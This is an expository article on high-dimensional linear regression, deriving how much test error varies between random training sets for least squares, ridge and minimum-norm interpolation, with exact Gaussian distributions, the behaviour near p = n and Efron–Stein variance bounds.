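# How much test error varies between random training sets in high-dimensional regression, and when one run is representative

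## What changes when the training set is redrawn

Linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of other numbers. An analyst gathers a training set of n examples, each with p measured features (the input) and one outcome (the label), and looks for p weights, called coefficients, that bring the weighted sums of the features close to the labels. The fitted model is then judged by its test error, which is its average squared error on new examples from the same source. Because the training examples are drawn at random, a second analyst who gathers n fresh examples gets different coefficients and a different test error.

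With few examples and few features, the test errors from two random training sets can differ widely. In high-dimensional regression, where the number of features p is in the hundreds or thousands and may exceed the number of examples n, the two errors are often nearly equal. When they are, an analyst learns almost as much from one run as from the average of many. Most of the theory concerns that average. Zhu and Lu (2026) point out in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* that a good average does not determine how often severe errors occur. Han and Xu (2023) similarly object in *The distribution of Ridgeless least squares interpolators* that, for some of the estimators below, earlier work looked only at prediction error and left the random behaviour of the coefficients poorly understood.

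### The model and three ways to fit it

The standard setting, which Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, also adopt, is a linear model with random inputs. Each input x is a vector of p features with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The label is

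y = x·β + ε,

where β is a fixed vector of true coefficients, unknown to the analyst, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent of x. Write X for the n × p matrix whose rows are the training inputs, y for the vector of the n training labels and ε for the vector of their noise terms.

Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared misses on the training set. If p is at most n and no feature is a combination of the others, the minimiser is unique:

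β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Once p exceeds n, infinitely many coefficient vectors achieve the minimum and the inverse no longer exists. Minimum-norm least squares takes the shortest of them,

β̂ = (XᵀX)⁺Xᵀy,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix along the directions where it is non-zero and leaves the others at zero. If X has rank n, this fit passes exactly through every training label; statisticians then say that it interpolates the data. The choice of the shortest vector is less arbitrary than it looks, since gradient descent (repeated small steps downhill on the squared misses) converges to the same solution when it starts from zero with small enough steps.

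Ridge regression adds a penalty λ > 0 on the squared length of the coefficient vector. It minimises ‖y − Xb‖²/n + λ‖b‖² over b, which gives

β̂ = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

As λ shrinks to zero, the ridge estimator becomes the minimum-norm solution, hence the name "ridgeless" regression. *Moment bounds for condition numbers and singular values* (Sarkar, Khare and Srivastava, 2026) uses λ for the penalty where Hastie and colleagues use nλ, so with a constant λ in the 2026 paper's formula, the penalty weakens relative to the data as n grows.

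### A random number above a fixed floor

Take a fitted model β̂, hold its training set fixed, and draw a new example (x₀, y₀). The miss is

y₀ − x₀·β̂ = x₀·(β − β̂) + ε₀.

Now square it and average over the new example. The cross term vanishes, because ε₀ has mean zero and is independent of everything else, and what remains is

test error = σ² + (β̂ − β)ᵀ Σ (β̂ − β).

No choice of coefficients can reduce the first term. The second term is the excess error, which is the squared error in the coefficients weighted by the feature covariance, so a coefficient error adds more in a direction where the inputs vary widely than an equal error does where they vary little. For isotropic inputs, where Σ is the identity matrix, the excess error is the squared distance between β̂ and β.

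Nothing in this formula is random except β̂, which depends on the training set. For ridge regression, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, write the dependence out. With S = (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹,

β̂ − β = −λSβ + SXᵀε/n.

The first piece is the distortion from the penalty, which depends only on the training inputs. The second is the effect of label noise on the coefficients. Redrawing the training set changes both. Measuring new labels for the same inputs would change only the second, and much of the literature uses this split.

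### Four quantities that share a name

"Risk", "prediction error" and "generalization error" can each have several meanings. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) carefully distinguish three of them in *Cross-validation*, but an experimenter needs a fourth.

The test error of one fitted model is defined for a fixed training set, including its labels. Bates and colleagues describe it as the average error on an infinite test set, and observe that it matters most to someone about to deploy that model.

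The noise-averaged error keeps the training inputs fixed and averages the excess error over the label noise. This is the "risk" of Hastie and colleagues. For minimum-norm least squares it equals

βᵀΠΣΠβ + (σ²/n) Tr(Σ̂⁺Σ),

where Σ̂ = XᵀX/n is the sample covariance, Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries, and Π projects onto the directions that no training input reaches. Theorists like this quantity because the label noise has disappeared and only the matrix X is still random, so they can bring in the theory of large random matrices.

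The expected test error averages over both inputs and labels, so it is a constant for a given fitting procedure and n. It is the natural quantity for a researcher to estimate when comparing procedures.

Finally, the error on a finite test set is the mean squared error of one fitted model on m held-out examples. An experimenter measures this after one run. It differs from that model's test error by sampling noise, which shrinks as m grows.

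| Quantity | Averages over | Still varies with | Symbol in Bates and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error of one fitted model | new examples | training inputs and labels | Err_XY |
| Noise-averaged error | new examples, label noise | training inputs | Err_X, less σ² |
| Expected test error | new examples, training sets | nothing | Err |
| Error on a finite test set | m held-out examples | training set, held-out examples | none |

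An experimenter with real data can never observe the noise-averaged error, since that would take endless relabelling of the same inputs. It is tempting to treat it as a stand-in for the test error of one model anyway. For questions about the mean this is harmless. For questions about spread it can mislead badly, as the standard decomposition of a variance shows:

variance of test error = mean of (variance due to labels, inputs fixed) + variance of noise-averaged error.

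Bates and colleagues analyze ordinary least squares with Gaussian inputs and noise, when n and p grow in a fixed proportion with n larger than p. They find that the label term is of order 1/n and the input term of order 1/n², so the corresponding standard deviations are of order 1/√n and 1/n. In this setting, using the spread of the noise-averaged error as the spread for single runs would therefore understate the variation by a factor that grows like √n.

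It is hard to tell from an error measure's name whether it holds the training inputs fixed or includes label noise. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, a 2015 work on ridge regression and classification, defines "expected predictive risk" with the training inputs fixed and the new label's noise included. The "risk" of Hastie and colleagues leaves that noise out. In *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, Stark and Steinberger (2025) first include the noise variance σ², then drop it because no estimator can affect it, and openly keep the name "generalization error" for the remainder.

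Two further conventions each remove a source of variation. Sarkar and colleagues measure "prediction risk" on the training inputs. For ordinary least squares, the noise-averaged excess error at those points is exactly σ²p/n whenever X has full column rank, so it does not vary with the inputs, whereas the error at new inputs does. Zhu and Lu, like several others, average over a random β with no preferred direction. When p exceeds n, the part of a fixed β outside the span of the training inputs varies from one training set to the next, and the averaging replaces its squared length with a constant. Zhu and Lu state this explicitly, and it does no harm for the rare large errors they study. But β stays the same when the training set is redrawn, so a full account of the spread has to keep it fixed.

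### Variance of the predictions, variance of the error

The bias–variance decomposition splits the expected test error into σ², a squared bias and a variance. Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, define the variance in the usual way, as how much the prediction at a fixed new input varies between training sets, averaged over new inputs. (In their small neural networks the prediction also varies with a random initialisation, and they divide the variance among inputs, label noise and initialisation.) This variance is part of the mean test error, and it can be large even when the test error hardly changes from one training set to another.

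A small calculation makes the gap visible. Suppose there are 1,000 isotropic features and each fitted coefficient is off by an independent normal amount with mean zero and variance 1/1,000. The square of such an amount has variance 2/1,000², so:

- variance of the predictions = 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1
- variance of the excess error = 1,000 × 2/1,000² = 0.002

Predictions differ noticeably from one training set to the next, but the excess error averages 1 with a standard deviation of only about 0.045. It varies so little because it is the sum of a thousand small, independent squared coefficient errors, whose variations largely average out. With a single feature whose coefficient error has variance 1, the variance of the predictions is still 1, but the excess error has a standard deviation of about 1.4, larger than its mean.

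How much test error varies between training sets depends on how many directions share the error and how independently they contribute to it, rather than on the number of features itself. If one of the thousand coefficients accounts for half of the mean excess error, the standard deviation rises back to about 0.7.

### How large is the relative spread?

*Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) treats the test error of one fitted model as roughly the expected test error plus random noise. We can measure the size of this noise by the relative spread, which is the standard deviation of the error across training sets divided by its mean. This depends on n, p, the penalty λ and the distribution of the data. By Chebyshev's inequality, if the relative spread is 2%, at least 96% of training sets give an error within 10% of the mean.

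The converse fails because a large relative spread may come from a few disastrous training sets while nearly all the others agree. For example, an error might equal n³ with probability 1/n² and 1 otherwise. At large n, almost every run then returns 1, but the mean is about n + 1. Sarkar and colleagues make the general point for ridge regression, where knowing the limit of the error given the inputs does not by itself determine what happens to its expectation. So "one run resembles another" and "one run resembles the mean" are separate claims, and either may need its own proof.

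The relative spread of test error, its standard deviation across training sets divided by its mean, also depends on whether the error includes the noise variance σ². Including σ² raises the mean but leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the relative spread of the total test error is never larger than that of the excess error. For ordinary least squares, Hastie and colleagues report that the noise-averaged excess error approaches σ²γ/(1 − γ) when p/n tends to γ < 1. Adding σ² gives σ²/(1 − γ), so the relative spread of the total error is about γ times that of the excess error. With 100 features and 1,000 examples, it is about a tenth as large. With 900 features, close to the peak in the error at p = n, it is about nine tenths as large.

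Someone who wants to know how far off the predictions will be needs the total error. Someone comparing two fitting methods needs only the excess over the noise floor, because the floor is the same for both and cancels. Suppose the methods have expected test errors of 1.10 and 1.08, and each varies by 0.02 from one training set to the next. Each error varies by only about 2%, but if each method gets its own training set, a single run of each will quite often rank them in the wrong order.

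## Exact distributions for Gaussian data

When the inputs and the label noise are both Gaussian, the excess error of least squares has a distribution that fits on one line. Write χ²(k) for a chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom, meaning the sum of the squares of k independent standard normal variables. For p at most n,

excess error = σ² · χ²(p) / χ²(n − p + 1),

where the two chi-square variables are independent and the equals sign means that both sides have the same distribution across random training sets. The result goes back to Breiman and Freedman (1983), in *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?*, who wanted to know how many features to include in order to predict new cases well. Leeb (2008), in *Evaluation and selection of models for out-of-sample prediction*, states it for the error of one fitted model with its training set held fixed, which is the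 test error as defined above.

### Where the formula comes from

A Gaussian input with covariance Σ is Σ^(1/2) times a vector of p independent standard normal variables. Let Z be the n × p matrix with these vectors as its rows, so that X = ZΣ^(1/2). Least squares misses β by (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε. The excess error weights this miss by Σ, and the weight cancels the covariance hidden in X:

excess error = ‖(ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀε‖².

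Two analysts with the same n, p and σ² face the same distribution of excess error, even if their features have quite different scales and correlations.

With Z fixed and only the noise varying, the vector inside the norm is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance σ²(ZᵀZ)⁻¹. Its squared length therefore has the same distribution as σ²gᵀ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹g, where g is a vector of p standard normal variables independent of Z. The length of g is independent of its direction u. The squared length of g is χ²(p), and this is the numerator of the formula.

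The remaining expression, uᵀ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹u, has the same distribution for every direction u, because rotating the feature axes does not change the distribution of Z. We can therefore take u to be the first coordinate axis. The expression is then the top-left entry of (ZᵀZ)⁻¹, which equals one over the squared distance from the first column of Z to the span of the other columns. The first column is a standard normal vector in n dimensions, and the other p − 1 columns span p − 1 of those dimensions. The squared distance is the squared length of the first column's component in the remaining n − p + 1 dimensions, which gives the χ²(n − p + 1) variable in the denominator.

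The numerator sums the noise over p directions, and the denominator measures how much of one feature is left after regressing it on the others. This remainder is large when n is far above p, but it has only one dimension when n = p.

Dividing each chi-square variable by its degrees of freedom gives a ratio that follows an F distribution, the standard reference for comparing two variances. *How many samples are needed to reliably approximate the best linear estimator* (Holler, 2021) states the result in another form, in which n times the excess error, divided by σ², follows Hotelling's T² distribution with dimension p and n degrees of freedom. Hotelling's T² is the many-variable version of the squared t-statistic and measures how far a sample mean is from zero, relative to the sample covariance. *When is Hotelling's T² asymptotically F-distributed?* (Li, Pan and Zhou, 2026) gives the exact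 distribution of T² for n Gaussian observations. Its denominator has n − p degrees of freedom instead of n − p + 1 because estimating the mean uses one degree of freedom.

Σ cancels only if new inputs have the same covariance as the training inputs. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, derive the mean when the covariances differ. The mean is multiplied by the ratio of the new inputs' variance to the training inputs' variance along each principal direction of the training inputs, averaged over those directions. A shift can increase the spread more than the mean. If the new inputs vary along only one direction, the numerator reduces to χ²(1), and the relative spread of the excess error is at least 141%, no matter how many features the model has.

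### The mean and the spread

A χ²(k) variable has mean k and mean square k(k + 2). Its reciprocal has mean 1/(k − 2) if k exceeds 2, and mean square 1/((k − 2)(k − 4)) if k exceeds 4. Multiplying the pieces gives

- mean excess error = σ²p/(n − p − 1), for p at most n − 2
- squared relative spread = 2(n − 1)/(p(n − p − 3)), for p at most n − 4.

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) derives the mean alone more quickly, using the known average of the inverse of XᵀX, where XᵀX is a random matrix with a Wishart distribution. This argument does not give the spread, which requires the full distribution of the error. Leeb derives the variance from that full distribution, and the result agrees with the formula above.

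The table applies the formulas to four cases. The range column comes from the quantiles of the F distribution and covers the middle 90% of training sets.

| n | p | Mean excess, in units of σ² | Relative spread of excess | Middle 90% of excess, in units of σ² | Relative spread of total test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1.11 | 74% | 0.31 to 2.6 | 39% |
| 200 | 100 | 1.01 | 20% | 0.71 to 1.38 | 10% |
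| 2000 | 1000 | 1.00 | 6.3% | 0.90 to 1.11 | 3.2% |
| 1000 | 5 | 0.005 | 63% | 0.001 to 0.011 | 0.3% |

With half as many features as examples, the mean excess error barely changes from row to row, but the spread shrinks sharply as both numbers grow. An analyst with 20 examples and 10 features might see an excess error of σ²/3 or 2.5σ², depending on the training set. With 2000 examples and 1000 features, nearly every training set gives about σ².

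The last row is the one to dwell on. A thousand examples for five features is a comfortable amount of data by any textbook standard, yet the excess error varies tenfold between ordinary training sets. Expanding the squared relative spread shows why:

2/p + 2/(n − p − 3) + 4/(p(n − p − 3)).

The term 2/p comes from the numerator and does not shrink with more data, so the excess error concentrates only with many dimensions as well as many samples. With five coefficients, extra examples shrink all the coefficient errors together, but the excess is still a sum of only five squares, and its relative spread would be 63% even with a million examples.

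A small relative spread also requires n − p to be large, because of the term 2/(n − p − 3). For a given n, the two requirements conflict, and the relative spread is smallest at p = (n − 3)/2, or about half as many features as examples. With n = 1000, that minimum is about 9%. An analyst who cares about the error itself would be unlikely to choose p this way, since the mean excess error at that point is about as large as the noise.

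None of this makes the five-feature model unreliable. Its total test error is σ² plus an excess of about 0.005σ², and the excess has a standard deviation of about 0.003σ². The total therefore varies by 0.3% between training sets. When Leeb describes the test error as highly concentrated around its mean, the statement concerns this total, whose variance is approximately

(2σ⁴/n) · (p/n)/(1 − p/n)³.

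The approximation goes to zero as p/n does. With few features, the total error is stable because its random part is tiny, even though that part is erratic. The random part is large when there are many features, but the total is still stable because the fluctuations average out.

Because of the dimension effect, ensuring that a single training set meets an error target takes proportionally fewer extra examples when there are many features. Holler asks how many examples bring the expected total error to within a factor 1 + δ of the best possible. The formula for the mean gives p/δ + p + 1, with p/δ rounded up. For δ = 0.1, that is 1101 examples with 100 features and 56 with five. An analyst with one training set may instead want 95% confidence that this set meets the target. From the F distribution, that requires about 1360 examples with 100 features, a quarter more, and about 120 with five,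 more than double.

Bates and colleagues compare label and input variance. For Gaussian data, known moments of the inverse Wishart matrix make this comparison exact. The noise-averaged error accounts for a fraction 1/(n − p) of the variance of the test error, and label noise accounts for the rest. With 200 examples and 100 features, the fraction is 1%. Studying only the noise-averaged error would then give a relative spread of 2%, although single runs vary by 20%.

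### More features than examples

When p exceeds n, minimum-norm least squares has two sources of error. It does not recover the part of β orthogonal to the span of the training inputs, and it fits the label noise. For isotropic Gaussian inputs, the error from noise lies within that span, so the two errors are orthogonal and their squared lengths add.

The lost signal is a matter of geometry. The n training inputs span a random n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional feature space, with no preferred orientation. It makes no difference whether the subspace is random and β fixed, or the other way round, so take a random direction and ask what share of its squared length falls in p − n chosen coordinates. That share is χ²(p − n) divided by the sum of itself and an independent χ²(n), which is a Beta variable with parameters (p − n)/2 and n/2. The noise part repeats the earlier argument with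 the roles of n and p exchanged. Altogether,

excess error = |β|² · Beta((p − n)/2, n/2) + σ² · χ²(n)/χ²(p − n + 1).

The two terms are independent because, for Gaussian inputs, the orientation of the subspace is independent of the inputs' lengths and the angles between them. The Beta variable has mean 1 − n/p and variance 2n(p − n)/(p²(p + 2)). This variance matches the one Li and colleagues give for the projection of a fixed vector onto the null space of a Gaussian matrix. The formula for p > n requires isotropic inputs, unlike the one for p at most n. With unequal variances, the training inputs tend to align with the high-variance directions, and Σ no longer cancels from the noise term.

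Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, provide a check on the means. Their Theorem 1 gives the expected test error for every n and p. It credits the range up to n to Breiman and Freedman and extends it beyond. When the model includes all relevant features, the theorem reads

- σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)) for p at most n − 2
- infinity for p from n − 1 to n + 1
- |β|²(1 − n/p) + σ²(1 + n/(p − n − 1)) for p at least n + 2.

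Subtract σ² and the finite cases match the means of the exact laws. (They go on to bound the probability that the error strays far from such values, an example of the general concentration results in the next section.)

The theorem also covers models that leave out relevant features. An omitted Gaussian feature, independent of the included ones, acts as additional label noise. If the omitted coefficients have squared length b², then σ² + b² replaces σ² throughout the formula for test error. Belkin and colleagues illustrate the effect on the mean with 100 candidate features, 40 examples, |β| = 1 and σ² = 0.04, and the exact laws also give the spread. If all the coefficients have size 0.1 and the model fits only 20 of the features, the expected test error is 1.72, with a standard deviation of 0.42. Always predicting zero would do better, with an error of 1.04. With all 100 features, the mean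 drops to 0.67 and the standard deviation to 0.07. The 100-feature model, which interpolates its training data, is more accurate and varies less here, chiefly because it leaves out no relevant features that would act as noise.

### Nakkiran's example

A larger case shows how the spread in test error changes with the number of training examples. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) varies that number while fixing 1000 isotropic Gaussian features, |β| = 1 and σ = 0.1.

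When n = 500, the training inputs span half the dimensions, so the lost signal averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.0223. The noise part averages 0.01 × 500/499, or 0.0100, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. The excess error is about 0.51 with a standard deviation of about 0.022, a relative spread of 4.4%.

Almost all of this variation comes from which half of the space the inputs happen to span, and almost none from noise in the labels. With fewer features than examples, almost all of it came from the label noise, so averaging the error over that noise removed nearly the whole spread. Here the same averaging preserves nearly all of the spread, provided that β stays fixed. If β were also averaged over all directions, only the noise part of the error would still vary, and the apparent standard deviation would fall from 0.022 to about 0.0009.

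The same calculation at other sample sizes gives:

| Examples n | Mean excess error | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.013 | 1.5% |
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.022 | 4.4% |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.019 | 10% |
| 990 | 1.11 | 0.59 | 53% |
| 1000 | infinite (median about 22) | infinite | undefined |
| 1010 | 1.11 | 0.60 | 54% |
| 1500 | 0.020 | 0.0016 | 7.8% |

Nakkiran studies the effect shown in the second column. Between 900 and 1000 examples, more data makes the fitted model worse on average, because the error from fitting noise grows faster than the error from missing signal shrinks. The last column matters just as much to anyone who plans to run the experiment once. A single run gives the mean to within a few per cent at 100 or 500 examples, but little more than its order of magnitude at 990.

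The main figure in Nakkiran's note shows the mean total test error over 50 trials as a solid line and single trials as separate points. At 500 examples, the mean is 0.52. By the exact law, the points should scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.022, or about 4%, and the line should lie within about 0.003 of the true mean. One trial therefore estimates the mean nearly as well as 50 do at that sample size. Nakkiran also compares the experiment with an approximate formula for the mean, in which the noise part is σ²n/(p − n). The exact denominator is p − n − 1, but the difference is negligible at 500 examples. At 990, the approximation gives a noise part of 0.99 where the exact mean is 1.10, and at 999 it gives 9.99 where the exact mean is infinite.

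### Why the moments become infinite near p = n

On both sides of the interpolation threshold, the noise part of the excess error has a chi-square denominator with |n − p| + 1 degrees of freedom. Far from the threshold, the degrees of freedom are large and the denominator stays close to its mean. At p = n, there is only one degree of freedom, and the excess error is σ²χ²(n) divided by the square of a standard normal variable. That variable falls within 0.1 of zero about one time in twelve, which makes the excess error at least 100 times the numerator.

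The density of a χ²(k) variable near zero is proportional to x^(k/2 − 1), so the probability that its reciprocal exceeds a large number t falls off like t^(−k/2). The reciprocal has a finite mean only if k is above 2, and a finite variance only if k is above 4. With k = |n − p| + 1, the mean excess error is infinite when p and n differ by at most 1, and the variance is infinite when they differ by at most 3.

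Nakkiran describes the mechanism in terms of the data. When a training set with fewer examples than features gains one more, the noise part grows by a fraction whose denominator is the squared length of the new input's component outside the span of the earlier ones. For Gaussian inputs, this squared length follows a χ²(p − n) distribution, where n is the number of examples before the addition. If 500 dimensions remain outside the span, the new input is sure to have a substantial component in them, and Nakkiran's heuristic of replacing the denominator by its mean, p − n, works well. If only one dimension remains, the new input's component in it may be close to zero. The model must still fit the new label exactly, including its noise, and can only do so by putting a huge coefficient on that small component.

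Every method that interpolates noisy labels has infinite mean test error at p = n and p = n + 1, so the minimum-norm rule's choice among interpolating fits is not to blame for the divergence there. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) shows this with an ideal fit that knows the true coefficients and the covariance, and picks the interpolating coefficient vector with the lowest test error. Its expected test error is σ²(1 + n/(p − n − 1)). This fit loses no signal, but noise adds as much to its expected error as to that of the minimum-norm fit with isotropic inputs.

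When the excess error has an infinite mean, its average over simulated runs tends to keep growing as runs are added. In Nakkiran's setting with p = n = 1000, the numerator hardly varies, so the excess error is close to 10 divided by a χ²(1) variable, with a median of about 22. The average of M independent reciprocals of χ²(1) variables has the same distribution as M times a single one. Averaging 50 runs therefore typically gives about 50 times the median, or 1100, and averaging 5000 runs gives about 110,000. The average grows because a larger batch is more likely to include a run with an extremely large error. About one run in nineteen exceeds a hundred times the median.

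The sample median does not have this problem. With 50 runs, it would fall between roughly 16 and 31 about two-thirds of the time, and with more runs that range would narrow in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs. The table shows how the average behaves at each distance from the threshold.

| Distance \|n − p\| | Mean | Variance | Average of M runs, as M grows |
|---|---|---|---|
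| 0 | infinite | infinite | grows in proportion to M |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | grows like log M |
| 2 | finite | infinite | settles, with an error shrinking only like M^(−1/3) |
| 3 | finite | infinite | settles slightly more slowly than 1/√M |
| 4 or more | finite | finite | settles like 1/√M |

Even where the mean exists, it may be far from the error of most runs. With n large and p = n − 2, the mean excess error is about nσ², but the median is about 0.42nσ². A plot of average error near the peak can therefore be a misleading guide to a single run, and the height of the plotted peak depends on how many trials were averaged.

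### How much depends on the Gaussian assumption?

The noise need not be Gaussian for the exact law to be nearly right, so long as the inputs are. Rotating the examples among themselves does not alter the distribution of Z, so the noise vector affects the excess error only through its length. For p at most n, the excess is ‖ε‖² times a factor whose distribution is the same for every kind of noise. The mean is therefore unchanged. If s² is the squared relative spread under Gaussian noise, then under other noise it becomes

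s² + κ(1 + s²)/(n + 2),

where κ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, which is zero for a normal variable. Laplace noise, with its sharper peak and heavier tails, has κ = 3. With 2000 examples and 1000 features it raises the relative spread from 6.3% to 7.4%. With five features and 1000 examples it changes almost nothing. Noise with an infinite fourth moment would be another matter, since κ would then be infinite too.

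Non-Gaussian inputs are harder because the rotations used in the derivation are no longer available. Li and colleagues give a partial result. They study Hotelling's T², which is not the excess error of a regression for non-Gaussian data. But they reduce it to the squared distance between a vector of ones and the span of the rows of a random matrix with independent, identically distributed entries, which is, up to scale, the lost signal of minimum-norm least squares when all the true coefficients are equal. They prove that if the entries have a symmetric distribution with finite variance, the distribution derived for Gaussian entries remains accurate as the matrix grows, whether or not its two dimensions are close to each other.

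Skewed entries need lighter tails for the law to hold. When the dimensions grow in a fixed ratio, the probability of exceeding x must fall faster than x^(−5/2). A suitably centred Pareto variable with tail exponent α between 2 and 5/2 violates this condition, and the law fails. In regression, the lost signal then drops below its Gaussian mean by far more than the Gaussian standard deviation. The squared distance is of order p and the displacement is of order p^(3 − α), which is smaller whenever α exceeds 2, so the Gaussian formula still gives the right leading value for the lost signal but the wrong deviation from it.

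Leeb simulated ordinary least squares with 700 or 1300 examples and up to 1000 features. The features and the noise were each drawn from a normal, an exponential or a two-valued distribution. Plots of test error against model size were visually indistinguishable across the nine combinations, and redrawing the training data left the results essentially unchanged. However, the features were all independent of one another, as are the matrix entries in the theorem of Li and colleagues. A Gaussian input can have any covariance and still be a linear mixture of independent parts. Real inputs are seldom such mixtures, and for them the variance of the test error has to be derived without using the exact distribution.

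## General bounds on the variance of the test error

The test error of a fitted model depends on n independent training examples. If no single example has much influence, the examples' effects largely cancel and the error hardly varies, whatever its exact distribution. The Efron–Stein inequality bounds the variance in terms of how much the error changes when an example is left out, and the Poincaré inequality in terms of how much it changes when an example is moved slightly.

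### The Efron–Stein inequality

Let Y be any quantity computed from n independent examples, such as the test error. For each i, let Y₋ᵢ be any quantity computed from the other n − 1 examples alone. Efron and Stein proved in 1981 that

Var(Y) ≤ Σᵢ Var(Y − Y₋ᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ E[(Y − Y₋ᵢ)²].

To see why, we can reveal the examples one at a time and update the expected value of Y after each. Every update has mean zero given the earlier examples, so the updates are uncorrelated and the variance of Y is the sum of their mean squares. The mean square of update i is at most the average variance that example i causes when the others stay fixed. Subtracting Y₋ᵢ leaves that variance unchanged, because Y₋ᵢ does not depend on example i.

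The inequality requires only that the examples be independent; they can have any distribution. The bound depends on how fast one example's influence on the error shrinks as n grows. If leaving out an example changes the error by about c/n, the sum is about c²/n and the standard deviation is at most about c/√n. If the change is about c/√n, the sum is about c², which does not shrink with n.

### Leaving one example out of a ridge fit

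For ridge regression, algebra gives the change exactly. Let β̂₋ᵢ be the fit to the other n − 1 examples, with the total penalty nλ unchanged, and let

S₋ᵢ = (X₋ᵢᵀX₋ᵢ/n + λI)⁻¹,

where X₋ᵢ is the input matrix without row i. Write rᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ·β̂₋ᵢ for the miss on the left-out example and eᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ·β̂ for the miss of the full fit on the same example. Subtracting the equations that define the two fits gives

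β̂ − β̂₋ᵢ = S₋ᵢxᵢ · eᵢ/n.

Now take the inner product of both sides with xᵢ. The left side becomes rᵢ − eᵢ and the right side hᵢeᵢ, with hᵢ = xᵢᵀS₋ᵢxᵢ/n. Therefore eᵢ = rᵢ/(1 + hᵢ), and

β̂ − β̂₋ᵢ = S₋ᵢxᵢ · rᵢ/(n(1 + hᵢ)).

Adding example i moves the coefficients in the direction S₋ᵢxᵢ, in proportion to the old fit's error in predicting its label. Dividing by 1 + hᵢ makes this change smaller, because the remaining error shrinks as the fit approaches the new label.

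The excess error is (β̂ − β)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β). Put a = S₋ᵢΣ(β̂₋ᵢ − β). Substituting the formula above, the change in the excess error is

2(xᵢ·a) · rᵢ/(n(1 + hᵢ)) + (xᵢᵀS₋ᵢΣS₋ᵢxᵢ) · rᵢ²/(n²(1 + hᵢ)²).

The sizes below hold when p grows in proportion to n, λ stays fixed, no direction of the inputs has a variance that grows with p, and the inputs and noise have enough finite moments (eight suffice).

- The miss rᵢ is of order 1, since its mean square is the test error of β̂₋ᵢ.
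- The vector a has bounded length, because the penalty keeps both S₋ᵢ and the coefficients bounded. The product xᵢ·a is of order 1.
- The quadratic form in the second term is of order p, like the squared length of xᵢ.

The first term is therefore of order 1/n. The second is of order p/n², which is also of order 1/n. Squaring and adding up n such changes gives a variance of order 1/n, so the test error varies between training sets by order 1/√n.

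### Where independence enters

The claim that xᵢ·a is of order 1 relies on a depending only on the other examples. The input xᵢ has length of order √p and a has length of order 1, so their product could be as large as √p. But because a is independent of xᵢ, the product has mean zero and variance aᵀΣa given a, and this variance does not grow with p. When p is large, xᵢ is therefore usually nearly perpendicular to a.

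This would not be true of the full fit β̂, which has adapted to xᵢ. In the extreme case, a model that interpolates its training data has zero training error but still makes errors on new data. Leaving example i out makes the fit independent of xᵢ.

A bound that ignores independence must cover the worst case, in which the coefficient vector moves directly towards or away from the true coefficients. The vector moves a distance of order √p/n, or 1/√n in the proportional regime, so in the worst case the test error would also change by order 1/√n. The Efron–Stein sum would then be of order 1, and the bound would not show that the test error concentrates.

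Ordinary least squares with Gaussian data shows how much this costs. The leave-one-out formula still holds at λ = 0 if the remaining inputs determine a unique fit. For large n with p/n = γ below 1, known averages over the eigenvalues of the sample covariance give the size of each term. Adding an example lowers the excess error by σ²γ/(n(1 − γ)²) on average, and the standard deviation of the change is σ²√(4γ + 2γ²)/(n(1 − γ)²). The Efron–Stein bound on the variance is then

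σ⁴(4γ + 2γ²)/(n(1 − γ)⁴),

which is (2 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the true variance. The factor is about 2 when features are few and 5 when p is half of n, and it grows without limit as p approaches n.

With 200 examples and 100 features, the fitted coefficients are about σ away from the true ones, and one example moves them by about 0.1σ. That would change the excess error by 20% in the worst direction, but the actual change is typically about 3%. The table compares the resulting bounds on the relative spread of the excess error.

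| n, with p = n/2 | True relative spread | Efron–Stein bound | Efron–Stein bound, worst direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 45% | 310% |
| 2,000 | 6.3% | 14% | 290% |
| 20,000 | 2.0% | 4.5% | 285% |

The third column is a little more than twice the second in every row. That gap is reasonable for an argument that doesn't require the exact distribution, although the numbers here did rely on Gaussian data.

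### Robust losses

Squared error is convenient because it makes the leave-one-out formula exact. El Karoui (2013), in *Asymptotic behavior of unregularized and ridge-regularized high-dimensional robust regression estimators*, carries the argument over to losses for which no such formula exists. Robust regression replaces the squared miss with a function ρ that typically grows more slowly, so that a few wild labels cannot dominate the fit. A common choice is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small misses and linear for large ones. The estimator minimises

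(1/n) Σᵢ ρ(εᵢ − xᵢ·b) + (τ/2)‖b‖²

over b, with a penalty τ > 0. The labels here are pure noise, so the true coefficients are zero. The inputs have identity covariance, which makes ‖β̂‖² the excess error of the fit.

El Karoui first shows that the full fit is close to β̂₋ᵢ plus an explicit correction. The correction has the same form as for ridge regression, with a shrunken and transformed miss in place of rᵢ/(1 + hᵢ), and reduces to the ridge formula when ρ is half the squared miss. The approximation error is at most of order polylog(n)/n, where polylog(n) stands for some power of log n. An error that small does no harm even in the worst direction, because it alters ‖β̂‖² by only about 1/n, up to logarithms. The main correction is larger, of order 1/√n in length, and for this part the proof needs the independence of xᵢ from β̂₋ᵢ. The Efron–Stein inequality then gives

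Var(‖β̂‖²) = O(polylog(n)/n).

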